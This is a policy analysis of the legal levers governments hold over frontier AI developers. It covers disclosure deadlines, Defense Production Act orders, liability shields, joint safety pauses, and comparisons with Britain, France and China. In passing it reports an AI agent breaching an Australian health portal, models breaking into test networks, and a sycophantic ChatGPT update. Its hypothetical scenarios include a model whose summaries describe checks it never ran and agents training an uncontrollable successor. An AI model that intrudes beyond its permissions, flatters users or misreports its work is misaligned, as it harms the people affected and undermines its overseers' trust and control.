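Turner and colleagues could measure what was missing because the regulator had a list of every trial, including the failures. Nobody has such a list for AI safety tests, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's 19 incidents are nearly all of the serious ones or a small fraction. A public register that listed each major test when it began, and its result later, would help even if some results stayed secret.

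### Telling delay from concealment

Publishing everything immediately would be reckless, so software researchers set deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes it whether or not a fix is ready. This gives the maker time to protect its users but prevents it from keeping an embarrassing flaw secret indefinitely.

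Under the same approach, a delay in publishing an AI finding is justified if publishing now would help someone do harm, the people who can fix the problem already know about it, and the secrecy ends at a date or event that the developer can't keep postponing. Outsiders may have to take the developer's word on the danger, but they can often check the other two conditions.

The cryptographic methods meet most of this test's conditions. An attacker could use them, and officials have told operators what to install instead. But neither the companies nor the NSA has said when they will publish. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. That would be a natural time to review the decision, though many other organisations will take longer. The NSA also has a reason to wait, because it could exploit a weakness until other governments learn of it.

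The companies' reason for withholding the exact discovery timelines is less clear. The dates would give an attacker little help, but they would show how long officials and developers knew about the weaknesses before warning anyone. The companies may have a good reason, such as hiding how quickly the models are improving, but they have not given one.

OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal looks worse. One of its agents got into the portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age. Unless OpenAI itself discovered the breach late, protecting the portal can't explain the silence, because the government was best placed to repair it.

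A fault in a model on a classified network is the hardest case, because there may be no safe date to publish it. If a model regularly mistakes ambulances for military vehicles, an enemy could exploit the fault until the Pentagon replaces the model, and the replacement might have a similar fault. The developer could instead report the fault to the Pentagon's inspector general and to the congressional committees that oversee the military, whose members and cleared staff can see classified material. The inspector general and the committees could then check whether the Pentagon had fixed the model or merely kept quiet about the fault.

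## How a government could protect a developer

A developer that takes a dangerous discovery to the NSA, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings, may want help in return. A government can defend it against thieves and saboteurs, shield it from lawsuits, let it cooperate with rivals without breaking competition law, or keep other regulators away from it. Each kind of help also gives officials leverage, because they can refuse or withdraw it.

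### Thieves and saboteurs

An attacker could steal a model's weights or corrupt its training data. Companies can hire guards and security engineers, but they can't spy on a foreign agency that is planning a theft. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argues that the government's intelligence and cybersecurity expertise would help developers protect their systems. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

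Two proposals in November 2026 called for a larger government role. On the 20th, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that recommended sharing threat information, strengthening defences and punishing those who extract the abilities of American models. Ten days later, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argued that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility rather than as a business decision.

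IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights, so it could help detect intruders. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to teach developers better ways to check their code, which can run to billions of lines.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that voluntarily exchange information about cyberattacks with one another and the government. It gives them limited liability and antitrust protection, according to the American Public Power Association. Congress let the law lapse in October 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. It is now due to expire on 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

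The 2015 law may not help much against distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of distillation in September. But the law excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, which may be all that a distiller with a paid account is doing. The law might therefore not protect developers that compared lists of suspicious customers.

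If a developer lets the NSA watch its network for intruders, the agency is also likely to learn about the developer's unreleased models. The developer may come to rely on warnings that it can't get elsewhere.

### Lawsuits

Suppose the Army uses a model to examine photographs of helicopter parts. The model misses a crack, the helicopter crashes, and the pilot's family sues the developer. Four laws or legal doctrines might help the developer.

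| | What it requires | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Government contractor defence | The government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed dangers that it knew of and the government didn't | A defence against claims over the design |
| Section 707 of the Defense Production Act | The harm resulted from complying with a rule or order under the Act | Immunity from damages and penalties |
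| Public Law 85-804 (1958) | The head of an agency agrees to cover an "unusually hazardous" risk defined in the contract | The government pays claims that insurance doesn't |
| SAFETY Act (2002) | The Department of Homeland Security approves a technology for use against terrorism | A limit on damages after a terrorist attack |

The contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about another helicopter crash. David Boyle, a Marine co-pilot, drowned off Virginia in 1983 in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held that state law could not hold a supplier liable for a design the government had chosen. But the Court added that the government would have no significant interest in which way the hatch opened if it had merely ordered a stock helicopter by model number.

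A commercial model looks much like the stock helicopter. Claude Gov is a better candidate because Anthropic built it using feedback from agencies, but nobody can specify precisely how a language model will answer every prompt. The developer in the example would probably struggle to show that the Army had approved whatever caused the model to miss the crack.

The text of section 707 protects a company even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied the section to McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines after officials informally pressed it to put Vietnam War orders first. If a rated order made a developer delay a hospital's requests, section 707 should protect the developer from the hospital's claim. It would not have covered the shutdown of Fable in June, because Lutnick used export-control law.

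Section 707 also does not require the government to reimburse a company for liability costs. Two companies had produced Agent Orange, a herbicide the military used in Vietnam, under the Act, and they asked the government to reimburse their contributions to a $180 million settlement with veterans. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996 because section 707 provides immunity from liability, not a right to reimbursement.

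Public Law 85-804 allows the government to indemnify contractors. The Army used it in 1998 to protect the maker of its anthrax vaccine. Under the standard contract clause, the government pays the claims of outside victims even if the contractor's top officials acted in bad faith, though the company then loses cover for its own property and for the government's claims against it. In the helicopter example, this indemnity would protect the developer best, provided the Army had agreed to it beforehand. No such indemnity for a frontier developer appears to be public.

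The SAFETY Act might cover a cyberdefence tool that failed to stop a terrorist attack, but it would not help after an ordinary crash. It was written for sellers of defences, so it would do little for a developer whose model had helped the attacker.

### Competition law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to cut output, whatever their motives. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Executives who agree with competitors to cut output can face up to ten years in prison, and injured customers can claim three times their losses. One company may pause development on its own, and courts are more tolerant of shared safety standards, but a joint pause by leading developers would be legally risky.

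An official's encouragement doesn't remove that risk. In 1940 oil companies defended their scheme to support petrol prices by arguing that federal officials had known of it. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval gave them no immunity, because they had not used the procedure Congress had provided.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides such a procedure, called a voluntary agreement. The original version gave participants sweeping immunity, and the government approved 30 agreements within a year, including some with makers of tanks and artillery shells, according to White & Case (2020). In 1975 Congress reduced the immunity to a defence, which requires a company to prove in court that its conduct fell within an approved agreement and that officials actively supervised it.

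Officials have used section 708 this year to increase production. The Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) records the department's review of an Energy Department agreement that lets nuclear-fuel companies coordinate. In June a Pentagon official said munitions agreements would let suppliers "essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026).

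### Whether rivals could pause together

The NSA's request for a pause in cryptography research is a realistic test case. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI want a single agreement that none of them will resume the work before mid-2027, so that none has to worry about the others continuing it.

The president, or a Senate-confirmed official to whom he delegates the power, such as Hegseth or Lutnick, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Weak encryption on military networks would easily qualify. The text now requires only that agreements "help provide for the national defense", which a pause could do. The U.S. Code's notes show that in 2009 Congress removed the requirement that agreements do this by expanding capacity and supply, though the section's heading still mentions expanding production.

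The official must then consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching the companies, and must also get the attorney general's approval before approaching them. The official's agency also needs published rules for such agreements. If it has none, it must write them and wait at least 30 days for them to take effect. Representatives of the attorney general and the commission's chair attend the meetings. The meetings must be transcribed, though officials can close them to the public and withhold classified parts of the transcript.

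Two people must approve the result. The official running the agreement certifies that it is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The attorney general, after consulting the commission's chair, must publish a finding that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose. That finding could be the hardest step, because the NSA's separate requests had apparently already stopped much of the research. The companies would have to argue that separate pauses are fragile, since each could restart if it suspected the others.

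A joint pause in training general-purpose models would be harder to approve. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include preparing for emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), so preparing for loss of control over a powerful model might qualify. But the attorney general could argue that delaying releases would harm competition less than stopping training. That argument is weak if the danger arises inside the company, but an administration that wants to win a race with China might prefer it.

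Section 708 is also slow. Lutnick's order took Fable offline within five hours of the first call, whereas a voluntary agreement needs at least ten days and could take months. The president can skip the advance consultation after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", which is too late for a pause meant to prevent such an event. A developer facing an urgent danger would do better to stop alone and seek an agreement afterwards.

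Once in place, the protection could even excuse a developer that broke a promise to deliver a new model in an emergency, as long as the pause was the main cause and the developer tried to limit the customer's losses. It also stays in force if the Act's compulsory powers expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). But the attorney general or the official in charge could end the agreement at any time, and anything the companies did together after that would be unprotected. American approval would also not bind foreign competition authorities.

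### Other regulators

The Pentagon can't excuse a developer from another agency's rules, but officials may protect a useful company informally, and Congress can protect one by law. Telephone companies helped the NSA with warrantless surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity for what they had already done, provided the attorney general certified that they had acted on official assurances.

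The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is evidence that AI developers have not had comparable protection so far. In mid-October the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By then OpenAI had a classified agreement with the Pentagon, and officials were still discussing sensitive work with Anthropic's Mythos.

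But a subpoena only begins an inquiry, and the commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It often settles for promises about future conduct. Still, Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Ferguson, the commission's chair, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force with officials who buy from and negotiate with the same companies. He could go easier on a company the task force needed, or press harder on one that had annoyed it. Nothing public shows that he has done either.

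A federal law overriding state AI laws would protect developers more broadly. In autumn 2026, senators were debating a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that any federal framework must replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asks Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further.

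Londono's argument is about the cost of complying with many laws, so support for a federal override of state laws is poor evidence that developers are being protected because of their security value. But an override would change who has leverage over them. California doesn't buy military AI and has no export-control office, so it has less reason than the commerce secretary to relax enforcement in exchange for cooperation. If a weak federal law replaced California's SB 53, developers would no longer answer to a regulator that was fairly independent of the national-security state.

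Other lawmakers want to increase developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's push for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

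### Less reason to be careful

Protection creates a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the yearly probability of an accident from p to q, the accident would do L of damage, and the developer expects to pay a share s of that damage. If only money matters to it, it takes the precaution when

(p − q) × s × L > c

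If $50 million of extra testing cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 to 1 percent, it prevents $100 million of expected damage. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage from an accident will do the testing, but one that expects to pay for less than half won't, because the rest will fall on the government, through its indemnity, or on the victims.

Immunity for stopping a model, by contrast, can encourage a developer to withdraw a dangerous one. Suppose leaving a model online carries a 5 percent chance of the same accident, an expected loss of $500 million, while withdrawing it would bring $200 million in claims from customers. A developer that expects to pay 30 percent of the accident's cost faces an expected loss of $150 million if it leaves the model online and $200 million if it withdraws it, so it leaves the model online. With immunity from the customers' claims,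 it would withdraw the model. The customers would bear the loss instead, and the developer might stop too readily, though ordinary contracts already limit many such claims.

The government therefore has a good case for protecting developers that stop a dangerous model, but a much weaker one for protecting them from lawsuits by the victims of an accident. Section 707 does not distinguish between these cases, since it covers orders to supply a model as well as orders to hold one back. Indemnity may still be fair where the Pentagon insists on a use the developer has warned against, because the Pentagon is then choosing the risk.

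The contractor defence can discourage developers from looking for dangers. The Supreme Court made suppliers disclose known dangers because they might otherwise keep quiet to save a contract, but a developer can't disclose a danger it never looked for. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, objects that protections written for military equipment can shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have anticipated. It would make companies liable for knowingly concealing serious risks or recklessly ignoring warning signs, and would station federal examiners inside the most advanced developers. The examiners may matter more than the liability, because they could run tests that a developer had reason to avoid.

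## Britain, France, China and allied customers

The US government can pressure or protect frontier developers partly because their headquarters and most of their staff are under US jurisdiction. Other governments have some similar legal powers, but few have a frontier developer based in their country.

### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. Developers take part voluntarily. Three of them have signed general agreements with DSIT, the country's technology department. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues joint research with AISI on security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) adds possible work on defence and a programme for sharing technical information. DSIT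 (2025) says the agreement with Google DeepMind is also "voluntary, not legally binding" and includes no financial commitments.

AISI usually publishes more about American models than American government testers do. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It disclosed that the test was limited because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access. Developers can benefit from AISI's reputation. When Fable went offline in June, Anthropic named AISI among the testers that had examined the model's safeguards before launch.

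AISI's access also depends on Washington. In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. One official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra only weeks before, so either the American review of Astra had already finished or the policy was newer than the official implied.

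The White House reversed the decision by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, whereas The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes a request. Developers that had seen Fable taken offline in June may have seen little difference between the two. AISI regained its access and later tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release.

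None of Britain's agreements prevented the interruption. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* with Britain had even included a promise to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI. Britain may have somewhat more leverage over Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London, because British law applies to the staff and offices there. But Washington can put pressure on DeepMind's American parent company.

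### France

France has its own developer, Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. Its models have generally been less capable than the best American ones, but many are open-weight, so customers can run them on their own computers.

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that its AI agency, AMIAD, signed a protocol with Mistral in March 2025 for closer strategic ties. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. It lets the armed forces and affiliated bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models and services. Marchandon (2026) reports in *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the software will run on France's own infrastructure. The ministry and Mistral are also researching robotics and embedded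 systems, with the aim of "ensuring France's technological independence", according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

France still depends partly on American hardware. The French telecoms company Orange and the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise won the contract for the ministry's classified AI supercomputer, and Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips. The US government could block the sale of future computers to France, though it can't easily switch off one that France already has.

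Choosing a domestic supplier also means accepting a weaker model. Suppose a ministry gets 100 units of value a year from the best American model and 80 from a French one. It would lose about 5 units in an 18-day shutdown like Fable's, so the American model would be the better choice in any year with fewer than 73 days of shutdown. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a tax office should probably buy the better model and keep the other as a backup. An army can't rely on the yearly average, because it may need the model most during a dispute with Washington, when a shutdown is also most likely.

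France's preference for a French supplier could also give Mistral leverage. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI. If Mistral refused a military use, France would have to give way, compel the company or go back to foreign models. No such dispute has become public. The French defence code lets the government requisition people, companies, goods and services when activities essential to the nation are threatened. It isn't clear whether the government could use this power to make a company retrain a model.

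### China

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand such help. Anyone who obstructs their work can face up to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution.

Lawyers disagree about how far this duty goes. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei argued in 2018 that the law did not oblige the company to plant spyware in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that such limits mean little if a company can't enforce them against the state. Clarke's argument seems stronger for AI developers, which also need regulators' approval to offer chatbots to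 the Chinese public.

There is much less evidence of how officials have used the law. No published case shows them invoking it against an AI developer, though the duty of secrecy means such a case might never become public. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters, without publishing proof, that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, had willingly helped the country's military and intelligence services.

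Procurement records are better evidence that the Chinese military wants commercial AI. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were private firms outside the traditional defence industry. A Reuters investigation in October 2025 found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek.

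DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a contractor can download a model and build a military product without asking the company. A tender that mentions DeepSeek therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek sold anything. An earlier DeepSeek model licence prohibited military use, but in January 2025 the company released R1 under a standard software licence with no such limit. Nothing public shows that officials asked for the change. The old restriction would have been hard to enforce. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had already adapted a Meta model whose licence also prohibited military use.

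On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, app or programming interface. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

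The draft is narrower in one important way than Lutnick's June order, which was mostly about remote access. Under the draft, a German company could keep using a Chinese model through an app, or keep running an open-weight model it had already downloaded. But Chinese officials could still tell a developer to cut off a foreign customer, and the developer would have little reason to resist.

### What American allies lost in June

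Britain and the European Union had no say in the order that took Fable and Mythos offline. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers losing tools they had built into their work. The disruption was probably smaller than the article suggests, because Fable had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked.

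The loss of Mythos was more serious for network defenders. Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). It had also offered Mythos to the EU in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). (Some reports say that the EU's cybersecurity agency already had access.)

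Allies also waited longer than Americans to regain access to Mythos 5. The organisations that regained it on 26 June were all American. When Lutnick lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic and officials were still working out which foreign partners could have it. In September, Mythos 5.1 again went only to American organisations. Allied defenders may therefore have been behind for months rather than 18 days.

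Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying for a British exemption, but an unnamed source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Officials indicated any relief would probably apply globally, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and the controls ended for everyone at once. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to MEXC. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical systems depend on one provider. Narayan called AI capability the central question for British defence.

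The allies changed much less than these remarks might suggest. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU took its case to the White House rather than to Anthropic. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, and G7 members discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the strongest models. But Britain had set up its £500 million fund for domestic AI before the shutdown. It had also agreed by then to work with Australia on testing models, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

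In October Britain planned tighter rules on reporting AI-related breaches of critical infrastructure, and more help for businesses facing AI-enabled attacks. Ministers also wanted to use frontier AI to defend government departments. If the models are American, this would make Britain more dependent on Washington, though leaving the departments poorly defended could be worse.

A trusted-partner scheme could make access more predictable, but it would also help Washington reward or punish particular allies. American officials already approve the organisations that get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary. An ally that wanted to regulate American developers more strictly would have to consider whether its hospitals and banks might lose access.

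### Refusal, publicity and the courts

The four countries differ less in whether they can compel a company than in what the company can do about it.

| | Can a developer refuse? | Can it say so in public? | Can a court review the state's response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A contract term, yes, at the risk of exclusion; a valid export or rated order, no | Usually | Yes, though often with deference, and export-control decisions are largely exempt |
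| Britain | Testing, yes; a binding surveillance notice, no | Testing, yes; a surveillance notice, generally not | Yes, sometimes partly in secret |
| France | A contract, yes; a requisition, no | Usually, except for defence secrets | Yes, within 48 hours in urgent cases involving basic freedoms |
| China | An ordinary tender, probably; a demand from an intelligence agency, hardly | Not about intelligence work, and criticism of officials is risky | Hardly; the law bars suits over acts of state in national defence |

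The entries for Britain and France draw mostly on law, because neither government has had a public dispute with a frontier developer over military use. The closest British case involved Apple. According to press reports, officials secretly ordered the company in January 2025 to provide access to encrypted iPhone backups. British law forbids recipients to reveal such orders, so Apple would not confirm that this one existed. It withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users and took the case to the tribunal that handles surveillance complaints, which refused to keep the basic details secret. American officials also pressed Britain to back down.

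The case suggests that a foreign government's leverage over an American company is limited. Apple could remove a feature from one market, and it had the US government's support. A frontier developer could similarly withdraw a product from Britain and keep most of its revenue, whereas Anthropic can't realistically leave the United States.

American law also allows secret orders. In 2008 Yahoo challenged a government demand for its users' data in a secret court and lost, and the public learned most of the details only years later. Anthropic could publish its objections because its dispute with the Pentagon was about a contract. A dispute over classified surveillance might have stayed largely secret for years, as Yahoo's did.

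A Chinese developer would take a greater risk by complaining in public. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the record share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, citing changes in regulation. The dispute had nothing to do with the military, but other founders could conclude that criticising the government in public was risky. A company refused a licence under China's 2020 Export Control Law can ask the government to reconsider, but that second decision is final.

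An allied customer has fewer protections than the developer. A British bank that lost access to Fable in June could not have asked a British court to overturn an order by the US Commerce Department. It could have complained to Anthropic, which was obeying the law, or sued in the United States, as the Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech did.

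## Four crises over a dangerous model, worked through

In a crisis, a weak lever that works within hours can matter more than a strong one that takes months. The main American levers compare as follows. Most of the times they take to work come from the events of 2026, and the rest are estimates.

| Lever | Who holds it | Effect | Speed | What it reaches | Can a court undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
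| Withdrawing a model | Developer | Stops | Hours | Copies the developer runs | Rarely; customers may claim money |
| Withholding the next model | Developer | Stops | Months | Future versions | Only if a contract or rated order requires supply |
| Ending a contract | Agency | Stops | Days | The agency's own purchases | Rarely |
| § 4713 designation | Agency head | Stops | Four days | The agency's systems and contractors' work on them | Yes, but judges defer heavily |
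| "Is informed" letter | Commerce Department | Stops | Hours | Exports, and perhaps foreign users' access | Seldom, and slowly |
| Pre-release review | NSA and other agencies | Delays | Up to 30 days | New closed models with strong cyber abilities | No enforceable rights |
| Revoking clearances | Agencies | Stops | Days | Classified work | Rarely |
| Rated order | Agencies with delegated power | Compels | Days or weeks | Existing products; retraining is doubtful | Yes |
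| Cutting off funds | Congress | Stops | Months | Programmes the government pays for | Rarely |
| Voluntary agreement | A senior official, with the companies | Protects | Weeks or months | Joint action the agreement covers | Yes, if companies stray outside it |
| Indemnity | Agency head | Protects | Weeks, before any accident | Risks the contract defines | Rarely |

The four cases below are hypothetical. Real events are a guide to parts of them, and the rest is conjecture.

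### A deceptive model on a classified network

Suppose a developer finds that one in every 500 summaries written by its commercial model describes checks the model never ran. A version with the same training runs on a classified network, where intelligence analysts use it. The developer wants both versions withdrawn, but the Pentagon says it can't do without its copy.

On the first day, the developer can withdraw the commercial version on its own. OpenAI says it can "rapidly roll back model deployments globally", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). In April 2025, it reversed a ChatGPT update within days because the update flattered users too much. A developer that does this loses some sales and has to make an embarrassing announcement. But a developer like Anthropic, with no access to the classified copy, can only warn the Pentagon and the contractor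 that supplies the system.

No general law seems to require that warning. California's SB 53 makes developers report four kinds of incident to the state. Three apply only when there is actual harm, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls. A model that deceives only its users fits none of the four until someone gets hurt. The developer would probably warn the Pentagon anyway, because the government contractor defence protects only suppliers that disclose the dangers they know about.

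Over the next month, the developer's strongest lever, the threat to withhold its next model, is of little use because it wants the Pentagon to install that model as soon as possible. Officials who distrust the developer may suspect that a hurried replacement is the "poisoned" update that government lawyers warned about in Anthropic's case. They would need to test it anyway. Meanwhile, they could limit the old copy to work that people check, or move analysts to another vendor's model.

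The damage depends mostly on whether another vendor's model is already running on that network. If analysts request 10,000 summaries a day, about 20 will be false. If another model can take over within ten days, analysts will receive about 200 false summaries before the switch, compared with about 4,200 if it takes seven months, as the removal of Claude did.

If the Pentagon still refused after six months, the developer could end the contract, but the Pentagon might keep its copy. A licence might require the Pentagon to delete it, but a court probably wouldn't order the deletion, because federal law generally limits copyright owners to claiming money when the government uses their work without permission. No developer is known to have tried to force a deletion.

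If the developer instead runs the model itself, as OpenAI says it does for the Pentagon, it could block the model immediately. But Trump told agencies to prevent this in his June directive, NSPM-11, and the developer could lose its contracts and be designated a supply-chain risk.

### A stop order that the developer disputes

Suppose officials believe a developer's new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the developer thinks the officials' tests are wrong. The June order against Fable, which covered only foreign users, is a good precedent for the first few weeks of such a dispute, but this developer, unlike Anthropic, can check its users' nationality.

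The commerce secretary could send a letter within hours, and the developer would probably cut off its foreign users rather than risk criminal penalties. But an American amateur is just as dangerous as a foreign one, and officials would need another power to cut off American users. Lawfare considered which laws might let a president require vetting of models. It dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 as requiring "stretched interpretations", and said the Defense Production Act was unlikely to provide a stable basis. A law that can't support mandatory vetting is unlikely to support a complete ban, so officials would have to persuade the developer, perhaps by reminding it of contracts and clearances it could lose.

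The developer would become more willing to fight the order over time. Suppose the order did stop the whole model, the model earned 40 percent of the revenue of a company as large as Anthropic, and none of its customers moved to the company's older models. The developer would then lose about $73 million a day, or $1.3 billion over 18 days and $13 billion over six months. Complying may make sense in the first weeks, but by the sixth month the developer would have a much stronger reason to sue, and a judge might have decided whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The government therefore has the most leverage at the start and would do well to settle for a narrower fix before a court rules.

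Stopping the model could also hurt the government, since its own defenders may be using it, as they were in June. If officials are right about the virus, waiting would do far more harm. But if the developer has already published the weights, the order would achieve very little.

### A model that only outsiders want stopped

Suppose the Pentagon and a developer agree to let AI agents train their own successor at a secure government site. Some of the developer's staff believe nobody could control the successor.

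Outsiders must first find out about the project. No law clearly requires the Pentagon or the developer to tell the public, and cleared staff can't reveal classified details. But any employee can resign and talk about unclassified worries. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. The warning helped bring the safety debate to wide public attention, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published his call for a slowdown within days, though not necessarily in response.

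Outside evaluators might also notice the project. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them the same kind of access as employees, which in Amodei's plan includes offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But the promise is voluntary, and it doesn't include security clearances.

In the first month, critics could sue, probably without success. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. People who fear losing control of a future AI system would have the same difficulty, since the harm hasn't happened. The government could also ask the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

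Congress has much more power over the project, but it needs months to act. In November 2002, newspapers drew attention to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search personal records for signs of terrorism. Congress cut off most of its funding the following September, though intelligence agencies reportedly continued some of the research in secret. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends similarly using this year's defence policy bill to limit military AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has introduced a separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.

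Who pays for the project could decide the outcome. If the developer used its own money and computers, Congress could not stop the project by cutting funds and would need a new law, which the president could veto. But staff might have more influence over the project, because fewer secrecy rules would stop them from describing unclassified work.

### A pause that every developer wants

Developers came close to this situation in September. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, arguing that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

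*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down individually. They object to an agreement, and cite the employees' statement as early evidence of one. So on the first day, each developer could announce its own pause with little legal risk, as long as it didn't promise the others anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused separately this year, but no group of frontier developers has yet paused under a joint agreement.

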